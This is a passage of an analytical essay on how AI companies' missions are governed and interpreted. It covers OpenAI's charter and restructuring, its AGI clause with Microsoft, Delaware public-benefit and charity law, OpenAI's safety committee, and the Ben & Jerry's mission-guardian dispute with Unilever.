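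The removal of "safely" has drawn the most criticism. Fortune reported concern that OpenAI would give safety less weight as it pursued profit. Willison's comparison shows the word only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI technology, so Fortune was wrong to state that every earlier filing had contained it. Fried told Gioino that the deletion was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security and the Foundation keeps a veto on those issues.

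Fried is probably right about the next few years. The one-sentence mission of 2024 was also close to the wording OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018. Still, the word "safely" would have helped one side in the release dispute. The director who wants three more months of tests could use it to treat safety as a separate condition, which an early release may fail. If the word is missing, safety is one part of the benefit, and the director who counts lives can trade it off against faster medical research. The protections that Fried relies on could also change. He said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

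The 2024 edit also removed the statement that a need for financial return did not constrain OpenAI. This removal arguably mattered more, because the statement was the only part of the description that covered what OpenAI's managers should do when making money conflicted with the mission.

Anthropic changed the certificate itself. In 2021 its stated benefit was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and Willison found that every later version up to 2024 ends with the "long term benefit of humanity" instead. A cautious director could quote the newer wording against a product that would bring cultural and technological improvement now but danger in thirty years. But most decisions would be easy to defend under either wording, so an amendment can matter less than a policy change that leaves the certificate alone, such as Anthropic's 2026 decision to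 drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, went further than either. It started in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and gave up the status the following year. Nobody had to reinterpret xAI's public benefit or find better words for it, because the company's directors no longer had a legal duty to balance it against profit. With no charity above it, xAI also had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

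### Changing a charitable purpose in court

Charities have less freedom to change their missions. A court can redirect a charity's assets to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Someone, usually the trustees or the attorney general, must first show that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable, unlawful or, in many states, wasteful. Traditionally the court also had to find that the donor wanted to do good in general and not just through one particular project, though many states now presume this.

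A well-known example is the will of Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who left money for a campaign against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before his trustees had spent the money, and in 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed them to use it to help freed slaves.

Courts do not grant such requests just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left her estate to charity in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco, and her oil shares turned out to be worth far more than expected. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A California court refused in 1986 because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin.

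Both cases arose because the charity's purpose was narrow. If Buck had left her money "to benefit humanity", her trustees could have spent it in Oakland without asking anyone. Cy pres is therefore unlikely to constrain an AI company with a broad charitable mission, because hardly anything it wants to do would require a change of purpose. Events outside the company are also unlikely to require one. A charity that existed to build AGI first would have to go to court once a rival had built it, but OpenAI's directors could carry on, because its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. The people who interpret a broad mission therefore have much of the power that a court would have over a narrow one.

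### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Some terms require a judgment only about whether a particular thing has happened, rather than about the whole mission. The most valuable of these was in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest outside investor. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had to decide when a system counted as AGI. In Hohfeld's terms the board had a power, because it could cut off Microsoft's rights to whatever OpenAI built next by declaring AGI. The board was hardly neutral, since OpenAI would benefit from the declaration.

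Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces several definitions of AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Estimating profits is easier than comparing a system with humans across most of the economy, as the Charter's definition requires. But a system might earn $100 billion from advertising and still be worse than people at most jobs.

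In October 2025 the two companies added a reviewer. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Two of Microsoft's entitlements depended on the panel, and a third did not:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
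- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 in any case, and would include models built after AGI.

OpenAI still made the first decision under these terms, because the panel's role was to verify a declaration of AGI, not make one. This arrangement suited Microsoft, which stood to lose if OpenAI declared AGI too early. The panel's role did not include judging whether AGI was benefiting anyone, and nothing in the announcement gave it a say in OpenAI's mission.

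The arrangement lasted about six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for identifying it had not changed, but they amended the agreement in April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) described them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder reported the same. They are clearly right about the payments, but it is less certain that the clause no longer applies to Microsoft's rights to research methods, because OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

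About four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Under the 2025 terms, it would have mattered to Microsoft whether this statement counted as a declaration of AGI. By September 2026, OpenAI could use the phrase without affecting the payments.

Microsoft and OpenAI solved their problem by making less money depend on whether a system counts as AGI. That approach won't work for the mission, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is about AGI and somebody will have to judge when the term applies. No panel has that job, so it falls to OpenAI's directors.

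### Who decides when OpenAI must help a rival

The same word appears in the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it. OpenAI said this might apply, for example, when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

Before OpenAI owes a rival anything, someone must decide, at least, that the rival shares the right values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI, and will get there before OpenAI does. The Charter does not name anyone to make these judgments, so they fall to OpenAI's executives and directors. The numerical example does not help much, because directors can disagree about a rival's chances as easily as about the chance of a disaster, and the figure describes only a typical case. OpenAI would also have to reach an agreement with the rival, which might not want its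 help.

OpenAI therefore both bears the duty and decides whether it has arisen, which makes the promise close to what Tallarita would call a privilege. The people deciding would have strong reasons to say no, because saying yes would mean giving up a race that OpenAI's investors have put money into, possibly to a company those investors do not own. An attorney general might object if OpenAI deleted the promise, but would find it far harder to object if OpenAI kept the promise on its website and never found a rival that qualified.

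The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention the Charter's promise to step aside for a rival, as Index.vn reported. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named those principles as the guide to its work. The company has still called for an organization that would let the world coordinate action, including slowing the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. But a coordinated slowdown needs the agreement of many governments and companies, whereas OpenAI could keep the Charter's promise with the agreement of one rival.

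The statement about the "AGI era" makes the promise even easier to avoid. The promise applies only if another project is about to build AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI's directors believe their company has already built AGI, they can conclude that no rival will ever meet that condition.

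## The board's discretion

OpenAI's directors make these judgments about rivals and AGI because corporate law gives a company's decisions to its board unless some document gives them to someone else. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The State of Delaware calls this the statute's central mandate in *The Delaware Way*. Writing a mission into the certificate gives the board another standard to apply but doesn't appoint anyone else to apply it. A critic who thinks the directors have misread the mission must persuade, replace or sue them. If the critic sues, the court will usually defer to the board, accepting its judgment unless it falls outside set limits.

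### The business judgment rule

For an ordinary company, the business judgment rule sets the limits of the board's discretion. Delaware courts presume that directors gathered the relevant information, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Anyone who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board was grossly negligent, which here means close to reckless. Otherwise the decision stands, even if it lost a great deal of money.

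Lawyers usually defend the rule by saying that directors know more about the business than judges do, and that almost any failed decision looks foolish afterwards. The rule also lets directors take risks, which stockholders generally want because they can own shares in many companies and survive the failure of one. The argument about knowledge applies well to the release dispute, since no judge is better placed than the board to estimate the chance of an attack on a power grid. But the argument about risk is weak here, because people can't diversify against a danger to all of humanity.

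Courts examine some board decisions more closely. When a board sells control of a company, judges may ask whether the directors acted reasonably, a test known as enhanced scrutiny. When directors are on both sides of a deal, they may have to prove that it was entirely fair.

### Balancing in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs, so their directors are also subject to the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one "specific" public benefit in its certificate, but any positive effect on a category of people, communities or interests qualifies, as long as it isn't only a benefit to stockholders as stockholders. Humanity is presumably a category of people, so a company can meet the requirement with a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

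Section 365(a) requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public benefit with the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but assigns no weights. If the corporation has no special terms, one director could count the sales lost in a three-month delay as a reason to release a new model now, and another could count the jobs the model would destroy as a reason to wait.

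Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A patient who dies during a delay has no claim against the directors for neglecting the mission, and neither does a city that loses its water supply after a release. Whatever the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity means, under this section the mission creates no duty to any individual.

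Second, a director who must balance the three interests satisfies all duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director whose shares would probably rise on release day can therefore vote for the release and still count as "disinterested." The same section protects disinterested directors who fail to balance at all. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on personal liability, so a company can usually spare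 them from paying damages.

A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the company's progress itself.

### The first court decision

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook was the first Delaware judge to rule on these duties in writing, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. Under its loan agreements, MPower had to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that already held about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert the roughly $109 million that MPower owed them into new stock at $2.25 a share,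 compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. The conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

Some of the stockholders sued. Cook held that a PBC's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, have no duty to get the best price reasonably available when they sell control, because such a duty would contradict the balancing that section 365(a) requires.

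Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b) and left open whether courts should apply a modified form of enhanced scrutiny to PBCs, in which they would ask whether a board's balancing was reasonable. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer, but that concerned only their own financial interests, and they had alleged nothing about how the committee informed itself on the other two interests. They also could not show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook equated that part of the test with waste, which requires the company to have received practically nothing in return.

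So nobody had to show that the deal was good for international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that MPower won because the stockholders never properly alleged a failure to balance the required interests, not because the committee's records proved that it had balanced them. It also reads the decision as requiring a plaintiff to allege that the board failed to inform itself about all three interests. If later judges apply that requirement literally, a stockholder who complained only that the board had ignored the mission would lose too.

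A vague public benefit probably protects boards more often than it exposes them, because a plaintiff must show that the board neglected the benefit, which is very hard when the benefit is as broad as humanity's. A precise definition is still useful for record-keeping, and the Cooley lawyers advise companies to adopt one because directors with a vague benefit will find it harder to show what they considered.

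Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose to have considerable protection. They are probably right, although the decision came from one trial judge and concerned a rescue loan, not the meaning of a mission. In the release dispute, the test would protect a board that read the safety reports, whether it released the model the same afternoon or waited three months.

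### Directors of a charity

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so its directors work under a different rule. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), with an opinion by Justice Walsh. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931. By the 1980s his grandson Fred was its only remaining member, which gave him the power to choose its directors. He secretly made his wife and children members too, and together they removed his brother and two sisters from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the case on behalf of the public.

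The Delaware Supreme Court held that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's directors any more than that of a business's directors. But a charity exists for a limited purpose, so its directors have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They have no authority to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. Fred kept his position, largely because the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him and nobody proved that his scheming had cost it money.

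Under this special duty, the Foundation's directors have less discretion than a PBC's directors, because they may not sacrifice the charity's goals for investors' profits. But the duty helps only when someone can identify a threat to those goals. In the release dispute, the cautious director would see a palpable threat in a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100 million people, while her colleague would see a palpable threat in the deaths of thousands of patients during a delay. A court that refuses to judge the wisdom of directors' decisions would struggle to choose between these views.

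The siblings also relied on a letter in which their father said he hoped later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. The court gave it no legal weight, because he could have written that wish into the certificate but did not. The letter might have helped them if the certificate had been ambiguous. OpenAI's certificate is ambiguous about what it means to benefit "all of humanity", so the founders' early statements could matter more in court than the Kirby letter did.

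The attorney general objected mainly to a stock swap. The foundation traded a large block of stock in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany held. Fred and his brother sat on both boards, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which nearly forbids trustees to deal with themselves. The court instead applied the looser rules of corporate law, because the founder had chosen to create a corporation. Under those rules, a deal in which directors have a personal interest needs the approval of a neutral body, such as a committee of independent directors. Without that approval, the directors must prove to a court that the deal was entirely fair. The court found that this one was, because the foundation received the market price and any other buyer would have paid less.

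### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general change these default rules. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that on "safety and security issues" the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice announced the same condition. On all other issues, the directors balance interests as the directors of any other PBC would.

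| Who decides | What they may weigh | Who else at OpenAI can block the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board, on ordinary business | The mission, stockholders' money and the interests of people affected | Nobody, except on a few major steps that need the Foundation's approval |
| OpenAI Group's board, on safety and security | Only the mission | The Safety and Security Committee |
| The Foundation's board | The mission | Nobody |

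Not For Private Gain regards the mission-only rule as the most important of the twenty concessions that the attorneys general won. The rule excludes some bad reasons for a decision. For example, a director may not argue that OpenAI should release a model because a rival is about to take its customers. But a director who privately worries about customers can argue instead that the model would help patients, and may sincerely believe that patients are what matter.

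Directors could also treat making money as part of the mission. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company and has announced that it will spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. A director could argue that a profitable release benefits humanity because it gives the Foundation more money to cure diseases. An attorney general could make a good reply that the Foundation is itself a stockholder and the rule excludes stockholders' financial interests. But the argument could influence a director who never states it. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee toward speed.

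The memorandum requires a contract that gives this committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds, the levels of danger OpenAI uses to decide whether a model can be released, would allow it. It therefore does not have to show that the company broke its own safety policy. Nothing in the memorandum lets it order the company to release a model. The cautious director can stop the release if she persuades the committee, but otherwise the company's board is free to go ahead.

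Using this power takes a lot of work. *Not For Private Gain* doubts that part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts. The *OpenAI Report Card* states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. It does give the Foundation a right to use the company's staff, research and models, free of charge, where the Foundation reasonably needs them for the mission. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have plenty of help if that board asked for it, though much of the help would come from the company's own employees.

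### Who decides what counts as safety and security

Suppose OpenAI Group's board has to choose between using next year's spare computing power for safety tests and serving more customers. If this is a safety question, the directors may not consider what the customers would pay, and the committee can intervene. If it is a budget question, they may consider that revenue, and the committee has no say. The same directors could reach opposite decisions on the same facts, depending on how somebody labeled the item on the agenda.

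The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, complains that the company's certificate does not define it either. The nearest thing to a definition is a clause that applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this clause as the definition. On that reading, any question the committee takes up becomes a safety question.

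That would be a strong power, but the committee's authority covers only safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and its approval right covers only company actions "relating to safety and security". If the company thought the committee had gone too far, the two would be arguing about the same undefined words. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that sets out the committee's authority.

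In practice, the company's executives probably make the first decision, because they choose what to send to the committee and how to describe it. The committee's chair can partly check this, because he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get. He can therefore object when executives describe a safety question as a commercial one, but this access does not help him with decisions they make without telling the board.

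Releasing a model with unfinished misuse tests is clearly a safety question. Lobbying against a safety law is harder to classify, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not expressly covering it. Only a court could settle such a dispute for good, and someone would have to bring a case.

### How the committee has used its power

Apart from the two formal requests for a delay that Kolter described in his testimony, there is little public evidence that the committee has used its veto. The company would find it hard to refuse a request from a committee that can halt the release, so the veto may normally work through such requests, and the committee may never need to issue an order against the company's wishes.

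That makes it hard for outsiders to tell who decided. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. The company chose delay in something like the release dispute, but this is weak evidence about the committee, because executives who agreed with the researchers could have held the model back without any pressure from the Foundation. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the committee's decisions on important questions such as releases. Such records would also show whether the committee had considered only the mission.

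### Class N stock

The Foundation's other main power is choosing the company's directors. In most companies, people who own more shares have more say over the board. OpenAI instead gave the Foundation a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation also holds ordinary shares, 26% of the total after the restructuring, but as Bracy notes, it could sell all of them and still control the board.

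Several terms in the memorandum protect this arrangement. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company may not change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other stock with the right to vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares help it block such a vote. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes must favor it for it to pass. If the Foundation sold the stake, it would keep the right to appoint directors but find it harder to protect them from investors who thought the directors cared too much about the mission.

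Class N stock may also protect the directors. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Founders of ordinary companies often use similar stock to keep control. Class N keeps investors from choosing who interprets the mission, but it doesn't ensure that the Foundation's directors, who do choose, care about the mission. If those directors were loyal mainly to the company, the critics argue, the stock's chief effect would be to strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft.

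### The same people on both boards

In autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined on September 9. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July.

The nine directors who sit on both boards owe duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries when they act for the Foundation. When they act for the company, they may weigh investors' profits on ordinary business, and the mission creates no duty to the public. If the company's board puts profit first in a decision about advertising, the Foundation's board is supposed to consider whether to replace the directors responsible. Most of its members would then be judging their own decision. By contrast, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it was judging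 someone else's conduct.

Kolter's position outside the company's board is the most useful of the several safeguards OpenAI agreed to, because it gives at least one person both full information and a single loyalty. However, the memorandum requires only the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, so the committee's other members may sit on it.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that standard, and serving on both boards does not disqualify anyone. The *OpenAI Report Card* draws attention to two directors whom OpenAI lists as independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Adam D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months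 after the memorandum. Neither tie proves that anyone put private interests first, but an outside body might have judged the two men's independence differently.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. According to the memorandum, the training is meant to ensure that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is accurate for the Foundation's board, and for the company's board on safety, but on ordinary business the company's directors must weigh other interests too. Training may help directors remember which role they are in, but it is unlikely to change what they want the company to do.

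One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend both boards' meetings know the company they are overseeing. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know less about the company and would depend on its executives for information. However, directors on both boards have usually made up their minds before the Foundation meets.

The Kirby case suggests a partial solution. If the Foundation had to approve a deal with the company, it could leave the decision to Kolter and Christiano as a neutral committee. If all eleven directors voted and a court found that the other nine had a conflict, they might have to prove that the deal was fair. Sitting on both boards might not be enough for a conflict, because the Kirbys also owned a lot of Alleghany stock. This remedy also suits deals better than releases, since a judge can compare a price with the market but has no similar benchmark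 for a release.

In that case, Delaware's attorney general asked the court to appoint enough outside directors to end the Kirby family's control of the foundation, but the court appointed none. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained one outside director by negotiation, in addition to the committee's chair. The directors who serve only the Foundation are still four short of a majority on its board.

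## Separate mission guardians and foundation-owned companies

A mission guardian is independent of both the company's managers and its investors, and has the power to put the mission ahead of the investors' interests. An ordinary independent director is independent only of the managers, because stockholders can vote the director out. An adviser whom nobody can dismiss is not a guardian if the board can ignore the advice, and neither is a director who cares about the mission but will lose her seat if the share price falls.

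The directors of the OpenAI Foundation are guardians, because they choose their own successors and control OpenAI Group. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are guardians too, although a large enough majority of stockholders can remove them. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that has combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit from the start. That arrangement broke down after two decades.

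### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for causes such as livable wages and sustainable farming. They kept control when they sold shares to the public in 1984, but by 1999 the stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted a board it would not control in order to get the deal. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected one another, and a director could be removed only if most of them requested it.

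The agreement gave this board a few powers and left everything else to Unilever.

| Matter | Who had authority |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and the choice of chief executive | Unilever |
| The "historical social mission" | The board, working with the chief executive |
| The "essential integrity" of the brand | The board, which could block the chief executive's decisions, including on trademark licenses |
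| Corporate charity | The board |
| Anything the agreement did not mention | Unilever |

The last row is what Oliver Hart would call the residual control right, and Unilever kept it.

The social mission was much more specific than any AI company's. The company's documents listed eleven priorities, including sustainability, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission's objectives could "evolve", but only in ways consistent with the company's history. The articles of incorporation described the mission as "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

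Even so, the categories overlapped. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. This was an operational decision, but the board concluded that it would devastate the local economy and so conflict with the social mission. By the board's account, Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. The two sides kept their other disagreements private too, although the independent directors sometimes considered suing.

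### The decision about sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s and sold it in Israel and in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the territory was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

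The two sides could not agree on the announcement. The board was responsible for the company's values, but the people who ran its website worked for Unilever's chief executive, who had them include a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that sentence and told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Staying in Israel while leaving the territory may also have been impossible because, as Fried and Reiter explain, Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales on the basis of location.

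Whether the board could do this depended on whether the decision counted as a matter of brand or of operations. The board's power over the brand expressly covered licenses, but Unilever had power over operations, and ending this license could end sales in a whole country. Fried and Reiter argue that the board strayed outside its mission, because a position on Israel was not among the listed priorities and was hardly nonpartisan, and because Ben & Jerry's had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel.

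Their reading is plausible but less certain than they suggest, because the same mission statement commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which could easily cover a dispute about occupied land. The point about partisanship is stronger, though it applies equally to the flavor Ben & Jerry's released in 2009 in support of Barack Obama's presidency.

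No court decided which category the license belonged to, because Unilever settled with both Zinger and the board. Zinger had sued over his license, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territory. He received the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register an Arabic one, but not the English name. The board sued Unilever the following month for breaking the 2000 agreement, and they settled in December.

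OpenAI's structure has a similar boundary. The Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety and security matters but not on ordinary business. When the two sides at Ben & Jerry's disputed their boundary, the side that ran operations had a large advantage because it could act first and leave the other side to sue.

### The lawsuits and the spin-off

The December 2022 settlement produced new disputes. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and promised not to withhold its consent unreasonably. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. After Unilever rejected her next choices, the board sued again in November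 2024. The board also accused Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza and, later, about President Trump. Unilever denied the accusations.

By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and it completed the split in December 2025. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws as it took over. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, forced out Mittal and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the owner had appointed.

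The former directors challenged these changes in the lawsuit already under way. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21, 2026. The independent directors had spoken for the company on its social mission for two decades, but Castel held that the 2000 agreement gave neither them nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names.

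Within days Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation entirely. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Cohen objected that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that the new directors have experience in civil rights, economic equity, free speech, and environmental and social justice. Their politics may therefore not differ much from their predecessors', but the old directors chose their own successors, whereas these three joined after the owner's new rules had emptied the board.

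The foundation received about $5 million a year until 2025, when Unilever stopped paying, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation plans to suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins its own legal challenge (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum disputes this account and says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. Magnum has called her conduct as chair "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

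Ben & Jerry's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026). The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still comments on American democracy and plans campaigns on refugees. According to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), Cohen says that Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump, and Magnum replies that Ben & Jerry's remains a "bold voice for social justice". Both could be right about different causes. If the owner decides which causes are safe, the company can keep a social mission that seldom conflicts with the owner's interests.

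### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter draw a general lesson from this history. Fried, as they disclose, served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Benefiting society is an open-ended goal, so a company cannot design incentives that reward guardians for pursuing it well.
2. If investors cannot remove the guardians, the guardians answer to nobody but themselves.
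3. People in that position may do too little, by giving way to investors, founders and employees who own stock.
4. They may also do too much, by imposing heavy losses on investors.
5. Doing too much can provoke a reaction that leaves the mission worse off, as the guardians themselves see it.
6. This happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, the only two companies whose guardians investors had no power to remove.
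7. Investors should therefore be wary of such guardians, and a power to dismiss them reduces the risk.

Earlier critics of guardians mostly stopped at the third step, so the fourth and fifth are new. Fried and Reiter call the combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the territory, but Zinger gained the right to continue them forever. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly over safety, but he returned within days and most of the directors left.

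The argument depends on both halves of double trouble. Fried and Reiter accept that if guardians cost investors money but advanced the mission, one might say the arrangement had worked as intended. They also say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Their advice is mainly for investors. A person who cares only about the mission could accept every step and still want guardians whom investors cannot remove.

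### How well the argument holds up

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are very few, and they don't claim that such guardians always fail. The record looks less alarming when counted in years instead of companies. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without an open conflict, and OpenAI had both investors and guardians for about four years before its crisis. Together, that is about one breakdown every twelve years, although two events are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

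Ben & Jerry's is also an awkward example for the first step. Its directors had a written list of priorities, and Fried and Reiter argue that the directors ignored it. If so, the trouble came more from having no one to enforce the limits than from an open-ended goal. If the directors did stay within their limits, they were doing what Unilever had agreed to let them do.

The second step has weakened since 2021. Magnum removed the guardians by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the removal's legality is disputed and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the guardians. That is fair, but the episode suggests that guardians' protection depends partly on how hard the owner is willing to fight to remove them.

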